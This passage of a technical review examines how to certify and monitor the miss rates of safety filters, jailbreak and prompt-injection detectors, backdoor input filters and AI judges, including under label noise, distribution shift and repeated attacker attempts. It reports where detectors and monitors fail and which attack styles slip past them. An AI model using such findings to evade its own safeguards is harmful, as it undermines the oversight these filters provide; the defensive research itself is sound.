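where n is the total number of examples, m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ is the correlation between misses on two variants of the same seed. At ρ = 0, a miss on one variant tells the operator nothing about the others. At ρ = 1, the filter misses all of a seed's variants or none. With 100 seeds, 30 variants each and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 3,000/15.5, or about 194.

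| Correlation ρ | 3,000 variants of 100 seeds are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 441 |
| 0.5 | 194 |
| 0.8 | 124 |
| 1 | 100 |

At α = 1% and δ = 5%, an operator who treats the 3,000 examples as independent would allow 20 misses. But the effective sample is only 194, which is too small to certify a 1% miss rate at all. Adding new seeds helps much more than writing more variants of existing ones, since at ρ = 0.5 even infinitely many variants per seed would raise the effective sample only to 200.

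The formula is a rule of thumb, not part of the theorem behind the rank rule. It corrects the variance of an average, while the rank rule depends on the exact probability of seeing few misses. The operator must also estimate ρ near the threshold, where the filter may miss variants of only two or three seeds. To keep the exact guarantee, the operator can pick one variant of each seed at random and discard the rest. That leaves 100 examples, enough for a 5% limit on the miss rate with one miss allowed, provided the seeds are independent.

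### Label errors in both directions

Harmless outputs labelled as harmful usually make a filter too strict. Suppose the bell curves are 2 apart, α = δ = 5%, and 5% of the 1,000 calibration examples are really typical harmless outputs. Their low scores pull the threshold down from about 0.24 to −0.12, which lowers the miss rate from 3.9% to 1.7% but raises the false alarm rate from 41% to 55%.

The exception is when the mislabelled outputs get high scores, and this may be common with AI labellers. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared three AI judges with people on 194 responses. People rated 15% of the responses dangerous, while the judges rated 32% to 55% dangerous. The judges' main mistake was to mark a response as dangerous when the model acknowledged a risk but declined to give harmful advice. The best judge wrongly flagged 24% of safe responses, so nearly two thirds of the responses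 it called dangerous were safe.

A guard model could easily make the same mistake and score those refusals high. If 200 of the 1,000 calibration examples are high-scoring refusals, the chance of a true miss rate above 5% rises to about 41%, the same as with 200 memorised examples.

Harmful outputs labelled as harmless do no damage if the errors are random, because the calibration set is then just smaller. The danger comes from outputs that both the labellers and the scoring model overlook. If these make up a share h of all harmful outputs, and the filter misses a share α′ of the others, the total miss rate can be as high as

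$$h+(1-h)\,\alpha'.$$

With h = 5% and the usual 3.9% average, that is 8.7%. No amount of data from the same labellers will bring it below 5%. An operator who is confident that h is at most 2% can still meet a 5% limit by calibrating for about 3%.

To measure how common violations are on Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues tune their labeller mainly to avoid false positives, because at low prevalence those distort the estimate far more than overlooked violations do. That priority is wrong for calibration, because overlooked violations can void the bound on the miss rate, while people can remove false positives by checking them.

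### Correcting the threshold for label noise

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* adapts the umbrella algorithm to calibration sets that contain harmless outputs labelled as harmful. It assumes that a share $m_0$ of the outputs labelled harmful really are harmful, along with a smaller share $m_1$ of those labelled harmless. It also assumes that the mislabelled outputs are a random sample of their true class. The apparent miss rate, measured on outputs labelled harmful, then exceeds the true one by

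$$D(t)=\frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\Big(\text{share of “harmless” passed}-\text{share of “harmful” passed}\Big),$$

where the quotation marks refer to the labels. The operator can measure both shares without knowing which labels are wrong.

In the example above, $m_0$ is 95% and $m_1$ is close to zero. At the threshold of −0.12, the filter passes about 45% of outputs labelled harmless and 3.9% of those labelled harmful, so D is about 2.2 percentage points. Subtracting D from 3.9% gives the true miss rate of 1.7%.

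The adjusted algorithm computes an upper bound on the apparent miss rate at each rank, subtracts an estimate of D, and picks the highest threshold at which the result is at most α. Estimating D takes extra data, so the algorithm splits the examples labelled harmful into three parts instead of two, and those labelled harmless into two parts instead of using them all for training. The proof allows the probability that the true miss rate exceeds α to be slightly above δ, but this excess shrinks to zero as the samples grow.

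The operator also has to supply $m_0$ and $m_1$. One simulation tested the effect of wrong values, using 2,000 examples with each label, 5% of them mislabelled, and α = δ = 10%.

| Mislabelled share the user assumes | Datasets in which the protected error exceeds 10% | Average unprotected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary rank rule) | 0% | 27% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 5% (correct) | 9% | 20% |
| 7% | 46% | 17% |

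Overestimating the label noise by two percentage points breaks the guarantee. The miss rate exceeded the limit in 14% of datasets with 200 examples per label, and more data makes this worse. Unbiased estimates of the noise also led to failures, in about 20% of datasets, because they are too high about half the time. The user therefore needs an estimate that is almost certainly too low. Correcting for noise with such an estimate still gives fewer false alarms than not correcting at all.

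Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the noise from the mislabelled data itself. They show that this is impossible without further assumptions, because different combinations of noise rates and score distributions can produce exactly the same data. They therefore assume that the logarithm of the density ratio between classes is a linear function of chosen features.

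Their classifier keeps the protected error close to α, though the error may exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. In simulations at α = 5%, the average protected error was 5.0% to 5.2% when the assumption held. It was about 6% for one distribution that violated the assumption, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 5,000 examples per label barely changed this. The unprotected error was much lower than with the 2021 algorithm, partly because the protected error averages about α and so exceeds it about half the time. Zhang and colleagues say that their estimates can also be used in the adjusted umbrella algorithm, which would restore the stronger guarantee. Given the results with unbiased estimates, an operator who did this should probably lower the noise estimates first.

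Both methods assume that label errors within a class are random. Labellers make mistakes on borderline and disguised text, so neither method suits the errors that worry a safety team most. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* leaves content-dependent label noise to future work.

### AI judges checked by people

Another approach is to have an AI judge label a large sample and to measure its mistakes on a small sample that people have labelled too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this to test whether a model's failure rate is below α. They estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR). A model that fails at a rate of exactly α should then appear to the judge to fail at a rate of

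$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

The model passes if its judged failure rate is below α′ by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both samples.

The method works well for common failures, as in one simulation with a failure rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. For rare failures, the judge's false positive rate becomes a problem. If the limit is 1%, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1.9% of the outputs of a model at the limit and 1% of the outputs of a model that never fails. The test has to distinguish these two rates, but 100 human labels leave the false positive rate uncertain by about 1 percentage point.

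Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when using the judge improves on human labels alone. When the failure rate is near the limit, a judge with a TPR of 90% needs an FPR below about 13% at a 25% limit, and below 0.7% at a 1% limit. They warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. The method certifies a failure rate, so using it to set a filter's threshold would take further work.

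Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's labels over the large sample, then adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, so there is no need to model the judge. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) applies the idea to calibration, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to models already in use. For a filter, the correction works only if the human sample includes some of the harmful outputs that the judge overlooks. If only a few outputs in a million are of this kind, a small random sample will almost never contain one.

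*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge on human labels so that, with high probability, its error rate is at most α on the cases it decides. It refers uncertain cases to people. The judge in the paper assesses whether answers are correct. For rare harms, a limit on the judge's overall error rate would guarantee very little, just as a low total error does for a filter. The operator would also need to limit the judge's error rate on harmful outputs, which would require a sample of harmful outputs labelled by people.

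### Filters calibrated without harmful examples

Two recent methods need no known bad examples at all. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, filter inputs to language models that an attacker has "backdoored", meaning trained to misbehave when an input contains a hidden trigger. A defender rarely knows the trigger, so SAFER uses only a set of clean inputs and the unlabelled mixture that it has to filter. It works in three steps:

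1. **Estimate the clean share.** Compare each input's score with those of the clean examples. About 10% of clean inputs should look cleaner than 90% of the examples. If 80 of 1,000 inputs do, there are about 800 clean ones.
2. **Estimate each input's chance of being clean.** This is $L(s)=\pi_{\text{clean}}\,p_{\text{clean}}(s)/p_{\text{mix}}(s)$, the clean share times the density of clean scores at s, divided by the density of all scores there.
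3. **Accept the likeliest clean inputs first.** The expected number of bad inputs among those accepted is the sum of 1 − L. Stop before its average exceeds α.

The introduction to *SAFER* describes a limit on the share of backdoored inputs that get through, which would be a miss rate. But the formal definition and the procedure limit the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted inputs that are backdoored. In the main experiments, 20% of inputs were backdoored and the limit, α, was 10%. Given 1,000 such inputs, a filter could accept all 800 clean ones and 88 of the 200 backdoored ones and still meet that limit, even though its miss rate would be 44%.

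Hu and colleagues tested SAFER on three text datasets with four kinds of trigger and two scoring methods. For the two models in their main tables, the average false acceptance rate was above 10% in 13 of 48 combinations, but never above 12%. SAFER usually accepted more than 80% of clean inputs. Many competing defences had false acceptance rates near 20%.

SAFER's guarantee requires two assumptions. The first is that the score densities are smooth and bounded, so that the estimates in step 2 converge. Even then, the proof allows the miss rate to exceed α by an amount that shrinks at best with about the fourth root of the sample sizes, so cutting this excess tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as much data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a good account of how SAFER behaves with limited samples.

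The second assumption, separation, is that no bad input scores among the cleanest-looking 10%. Suppose that 100 of the 200 bad inputs have exactly the same scores as clean ones. Step 1 then estimates that 90% of the inputs are clean, so SAFER calculates that accepting all 1,000 would keep the false acceptance rate within α = 10%. The true rate would be 20%. No method could detect this mistake from the clean examples and the mixture alone, so methods of this kind have to assume that bad inputs look different from clean ones.

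*OSCS*, by the same group, extends the approach to inputs that arrive one at a time. It updates its density estimates with each input and immediately decides whether to accept it. The experiments cover jailbreaks as well as backdoors. The guarantee again limits the false acceptance rate, though the rate may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks to zero over time if the data meet certain conditions.

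Both methods make the most sense when attacks are a large part of the traffic. On our service, a 10% limit would require no filtering, and a limit strict enough to imply a 1% miss rate would be about 1 in a million, which is far too small for any density estimate to resolve. An operator who has only harmless examples can still use the rank rule to cap false alarms, but not misses.

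## When harmful outputs change or attackers adapt

The rank rule assumes that future harmful outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so the guarantee can fail if harmful outputs change. It still holds if harmful outputs only become more common, because the miss rate is the probability that the filter misses an output given that it is harmful.

A filter's miss rate can rise without any new kind of attack appearing if the kinds it misses most often become more common. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3% of attacks buried in very long prompts and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. If 5% of attacks were stories and the rest were buried in long prompts, the probe would miss 4.95% overall. If the share of stories rose to 20%, it would miss 10.8%.

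### How far the miss rate can rise

Let P be the distribution of harmful outputs at calibration and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of outputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The outputs that a filter passes are one such set. The share of harmful outputs in that set therefore cannot rise by more than the distance, so

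$$\text{new miss rate}\le \alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

whenever the filter was within its limit to begin with, which has probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a filter misses exactly 1% of harmful outputs, and then 5% of those outputs are replaced by a new kind that it always misses. The miss rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. The distance is 5%, so the bound is 6%, which is almost exact. The bound is looser when the filter catches some of the new outputs. In the example with stories, the distance is 15%, so the bound is about 20%, nearly twice the true miss rate.

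*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same bound for average guarantees and notes that estimating the distance is impractical without the two densities, which nobody has for text. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) measures the distance between scores instead of raw data, which can make it much smaller. If harmful outputs switch from English to French, the old and new texts have nothing in common, so the distance between them is 100%, but a good multilingual guard model may give them similar scores.

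*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance. For a filter, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of old harmful outputs that score below it and the share of new ones that do.

Even this smaller distance is hard to estimate, because the estimate requires harmful outputs from the new mix. With 300 of them, it is uncertain by about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. An operator who has those 300 outputs would do better to run the filter on them. If the filter catches all 300, its miss rate on the new mix is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the distance.

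The bound is more useful for planning. An operator can leave room for unforeseen kinds of harm by calibrating for a stricter limit, as they can for harmful outputs that labellers overlook, but this does not work when the limit is already very low. If the scoring model rates more than 1% of harmful outputs as entirely harmless, a filter can meet a 1% limit only by blocking nearly everything.

### Repeated attempts

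The miss rate describes one random harmful output, but an attacker whose attempt fails can try again. If each try passed the filter independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be

$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%.$$

Holding that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.01%, and certifying such a miss rate takes about 30,000 harmful examples.

Real tries are not independent. Rewordings of one request have the same content, so a filter that recognises the content may block them all. But an attacker can also learn from each failure and stop doing what the filter catches. If every try has a 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the tries are related. The 1% may also be wrong, because an attacker searching for weaknesses is not drawing outputs from the calibration distribution.

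Jawad and colleagues tested some of their judge prompts against repeated attempts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They altered 30 malicious documents from BIPIA and tested every prompt on the same versions, up to 100 per document. An attack succeeded if any version of a document passed. The prompt that CRISP had certified at α = 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, or 2 of the 30. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers each let through 80%, one of them after 40 tries.

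On single attempts, the certified prompt had missed 2% of test attacks. If the tries had been independent with that miss rate, about 87% of the attacks would have succeeded within 100 tries. So either the versions of each document tended to pass or fail together, or the alterations made the attacks easier to spot.

This result is encouraging but limited. With 2 successes out of 30, the true rate could be almost 20% at 95% confidence. The certified prompt also blocked 42% of harmless documents in the main test, compared with 10% to 12% for the other two. Because Jawad and colleagues prepared the versions in advance, the simulated attacker learned nothing from being blocked. They describe the test as a robustness check outside the certificate, which does not cover attackers who adapt.

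An operator could certify a limit on the miss rate for whole series of tries by treating each series as one calibration example. The filter fails if any try passes, so each series is scored by its lowest-scoring try, and the operator applies the rank rule to these scores. The guarantee then covers attackers who generate their tries in the same way as the calibration series.

Limiting the chance of a miss across a whole series of tries can cause many more false alarms. On the bell curves with means 4 apart, keeping the chance of any miss in 100 independent tries to 1% raises the false alarm rate from 4.7% to 39%. Limiting the number of tries causes fewer false alarms. If the service suspends an account after three blocks, an attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each try succeeds about 3% of the time per account.

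### Thresholds carried to new data

Three studies from 2026 show how much a filter's false-alarm and miss rates can change on data unlike the data used to calibrate it. They set thresholds to limit false alarms, not misses, so they do not test the miss-rate guarantee itself.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in text that a model will read). For each detector, Biswas set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one public dataset, then applied the same threshold to other data. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as a fourth detector. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

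| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, from the dataset used to set the threshold | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Scams or misinformation inserted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% | 81% |

The miss rates, already high on the original dataset, rose in some cases and fell in others. ProtectAI-v2's false alarm rate also rose from 1% to 46% on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

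Biswas emphasises that the three released detectors gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero. This is largely because a missed attack has to score below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. The miss rates are more informative. Biswas also ran the attacks that were hidden in documents on two open models, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

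Recalibration would help some of these detectors more than others. For instructions that change a model's task, Qwen2.5-7B scored a random attack above a random harmless document 91% of the time, so it ranked documents well but its threshold was too high. If the scores for attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves with that much overlap, lowering the miss rate to 5% would mean flagging about 40% of harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 ranked an attack above a harmless document only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, so no threshold would have made it useful on these attacks.

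A change in harmless traffic can also make a threshold unusable. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) set thresholds for five jailbreak detectors on four language models, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate on curated instructions. On real users' prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded 5%. One detector flagged 12% to 27% of prompts in ToxicChat, another collection of real users' prompts. Each threshold was based on only 200 harmless prompts, but most of the excess was too large to be due to chance.

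Such a change does not affect a guarantee on the miss rate, but it puts pressure on the operator to raise the threshold, which can let many more attacks through. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real users' prompts, the share of attacks caught by a linear probe on Llama-2 fell from 95% to 71%, averaged over twelve attack families. Another detector caught 11% of one family at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Attacks in that family had nearly the same score, so a small change in the threshold or the scores could let the whole family through.

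*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests two monitors meant to detect when attackers switch to a method the defender has never seen. The experiments used eleven attack methods and four language models, and treated each method in turn as the unseen one, for 330 configurations in all. The first monitor compares each prompt's internal representation with held-out examples from every known method. It averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm when no known method fits for three steps in a row. The second accumulates evidence over the whole history.

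The monitor with the ten-prompt window detected 46% of the switches to an unseen method, and the one with the full history detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. The unseen methods that most resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

Qian and colleagues then added the monitors to two existing guardrails and tested the combination on recorded attacks that had originally succeeded. On their own, the guardrails blocked 40% and 30% of these attacks. Adding the monitors raised these rates by 7 to 10 percentage points, because every prompt after an alarm went to stricter review.

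The monitors process streams that contain only attack prompts. On a service where 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, the operator would first have to separate the attacks from the other traffic, and an ordinary filter cannot separate the attacks it misses.

### Reweighting the old examples

If the new mix of harmful outputs is known, the operator can adjust the old calibration set to match it. Importance weighting gives each calibration example the weight

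$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where p and q are the densities of harmful outputs at calibration and in use. The operator then computes a weighted miss rate. When stories rise from 5% to 20% of attacks, each story gets a weight of 4 and every other example a weight of 0.84. A set of 1,000 examples then has an effective sample size of about 680.

Reweighting can't account for a kind of output that is missing from the calibration set. The operator also has to estimate the ratio q/p, usually by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and converting its predictions into weights.

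In the single-author preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried reweighting old examples to match new ones, using the embeddings (internal representations) of four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. For three of the four, logistic regression separated the old and new examples perfectly, so every old example got the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had no real effect. A low effective sample size usually warns of this problem, but here it was at its maximum, about 300 out of 300.

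Part of the problem is that embeddings contain so many numbers. Leong randomly split examples from a single source into two groups and represented each example by a classifier's 768-number embedding. The regression still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on held-out data.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers restored some variation in the weights. Leong measured coverage, which is how often the method's set of possible labels contained the right one, against a target of 90%. On a set of real jailbreak prompts, compression raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the method failed again for both models. Leong did not check whether compression restores coverage on the other kinds of shift.

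We can infer little about miss rates from these results. Leong's calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, but correcting a miss rate requires reweighting old harmful examples to resemble new harmful ones. The method as Leong implemented it also has no guarantee. After compression, the effective sample size for Llama Guard was only about 20, while certifying a 5% miss rate takes at least 59 examples.

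### Combining old and new examples

An operator who has a few new harmful examples can combine them with the old data. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) develop a method for when both harmful and harmless outputs have changed. They point out that a classifier that stays within its miss-rate limit on the old data may exceed that limit on the new data.

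For a safety filter, the method first finds the classifiers that roughly meet the miss-rate limit on the new harmful examples and raise few false alarms on the new harmless ones. It then finds the strictest limit on the old harmful examples that at least one of these classifiers meets, and discards those that exceed it. Finally, it uses the old harmless examples to choose among the remaining classifiers, as long as those examples are consistent with the new harmless ones.

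The operator does not need to know how closely the old data resemble the new. If they are similar, the old data improve both error rates. If not, the result is, in theory, about as good as using the new data alone.

The guarantee is weaker than the rank rule's because it allows the protected error to exceed α by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of new harmful examples. With 100 examples, that is 10 percentage points multiplied by a constant. The rank rule needs 59 new examples to certify a 5% limit without this excess. An operator could use transfer learning to train the scoring model and reserve some new harmful examples to set the threshold.

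### Monitoring the miss rate

Operators want to know when a certified filter starts to exceed its maximum miss rate. If they repeat an ordinary statistical test often enough, it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops sequential tests that control the probability of a false alarm under continuous monitoring, whatever form the shift takes.

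A simple version works like the betting method of Xu and colleagues, but bets that the miss rate is above 1%. For each harmful output in a random sample, the operator multiplies the stake by 5.95 if the filter missed it and by 0.95 if the filter caught it, and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the true miss rate is at most 1%, the probability of an alarm is at most 5%. If the miss rate rises to 5.95%, as in the earlier example, the alarm comes after an average of 52 to 83 harmful outputs.

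That is a small sample, but it has to include harmful outputs the filter passed. On the service with 1 harmful output in 10,000, finding 52 by random sampling means labelling about half a million outputs.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a model's predictions to reduce the number of human labels needed for monitoring. It tests the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can delay an alarm. If a filter misses 1% of its first 1,000 harmful outputs and 5.95% after that, its average miss rate since monitoring began does not reach 2% until about 250 more harmful outputs have arrived.

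*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the labels with estimates of the model's errors. For a safety filter, the estimator would have to detect harmful outputs that the filter missed. An estimator trained on the same past examples as the filter may miss the same new kinds of harmful output.

Monitoring the scores also avoids labelling. Leong compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raised an alarm when they differed too much. This detected 87% of the simulated shifts without a false alarm. When using the most recent 100 scores, detection took about 40 outputs on average after the shift. But in these simulations, every output after the shift came from the new source, and most were harmful.

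In a simulation where only some outputs had shifted, those outputs had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor caught them 80% of the time. Two methods that accumulate small differences needed only 4%, but took more than 900 outputs. On the service, a new kind of harmful output that makes up 5% of harmful outputs is only 1 in 200,000 of all outputs. Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also raised the monitor's false alarm rate from 4% to 23%.

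A score monitor is weakest against attacks that the filter scores as harmless, because they barely change the distribution of scores. Leong streamed 22 attacks that had evaded one classifier, and that classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

A second classifier can help against attackers who target only the first. Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled another classifier. But an attacker who had full access to two closely related classifiers and optimised against them got both to rate the result safe for 11 of 20 prompts.

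### Recalibrating on a schedule

The operator can retrain or recalibrate regularly instead of waiting for an alarm. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues reduced a jailbreak detector's miss rate from 4% to 0.3% by retraining it every week, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. After the first month, they trained it on its own labels instead of human ones, which worked as well as having people label everything. They attribute the success to how slowly jailbreaks changed, and say the approach fails on completely new attacks. They also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

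The detector's own labels cannot replace a calibration set, even if they work well for training, because the detector labels every harmful output it misses as harmless. The operator also has to set a new threshold after each retraining.

Changing a small part of a detector's reference data can change which attacks it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 reference examples in one detector and recalibrated it to the same false alarm rate. On Llama-3, the detection rate for one family of attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average rate for the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the average rate for the other families from 47% to 10%.

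Suppose an operator wants to keep the miss rate within 1% and calibrates for 0.5% to leave a safety margin, which takes at least 598 harmful examples. If the miss rate then rises by 0.6 percentage points a month, the average rate that Piet and colleagues measured, the margin lasts less than four weeks.

Each new threshold also brings a new chance of exceeding the miss-rate limit, α. With 12 independent monthly calibrations at δ = 5%, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds α can be as high as 46%, even without drift between calibrations. To keep that chance within 5% for the year, the operator can use δ/12 each month. At α = 1%, this raises the minimum number of harmful examples from 299 to 546 per month.

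Reusing older examples saves labelling but brings back the shift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* can give older examples less weight, with the weights fixed in advance, and shows that the loss in the average guarantee is at most a weighted average of the distances between old and new scores. If the distance grows by one step each month, weighting the last 12 months equally gives an average distance of 5.5 steps. Using only the last three months reduces it to one step but leaves a quarter of the examples.

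### Verifying a region instead of sampling

Formal verification tries to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region, including points an attacker might choose. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply it to three toxic-text classifiers they built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

They do not verify the whole network. They run 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and record the list of numbers that reaches its final step. They then draw a box around these points, or several boxes around clusters of them. The final step computes a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant b, and a higher sum means a higher score. If the i-th number ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in the box and has weight $w_i$, the lowest possible sum is

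$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\,w_i u_i)+b.$$

If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

None of the three classifiers passed. Kezins and colleagues tried one box and several, each at two thresholds, and in every case the boxes contained a point that the classifier would rate as harmless.

The worst corner of the box may not correspond to any real text, so this is less alarming than it sounds. That corner combines the least toxic-looking value of every number. Suppose a classifier adds up 4,096 numbers that vary independently and contribute equally to the sum. At the worst corner of a box around 10,000 examples, the sum would be about 250 standard deviations below the average for toxic text. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert such a point back into text.

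They also fitted bell curves to the toxic examples and calculated how much of the modelled distribution each classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two errors, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. This version again assumes a distribution for harmful text, and also assumes its shape.

If a box had passed, the certificate would have covered any text whose numbers fall inside it, no matter how an attacker wrote the text. But the box for Llama contained only 23% of held-out toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most toxic text of a familiar kind, and a new kind of harm could fall entirely outside the box.
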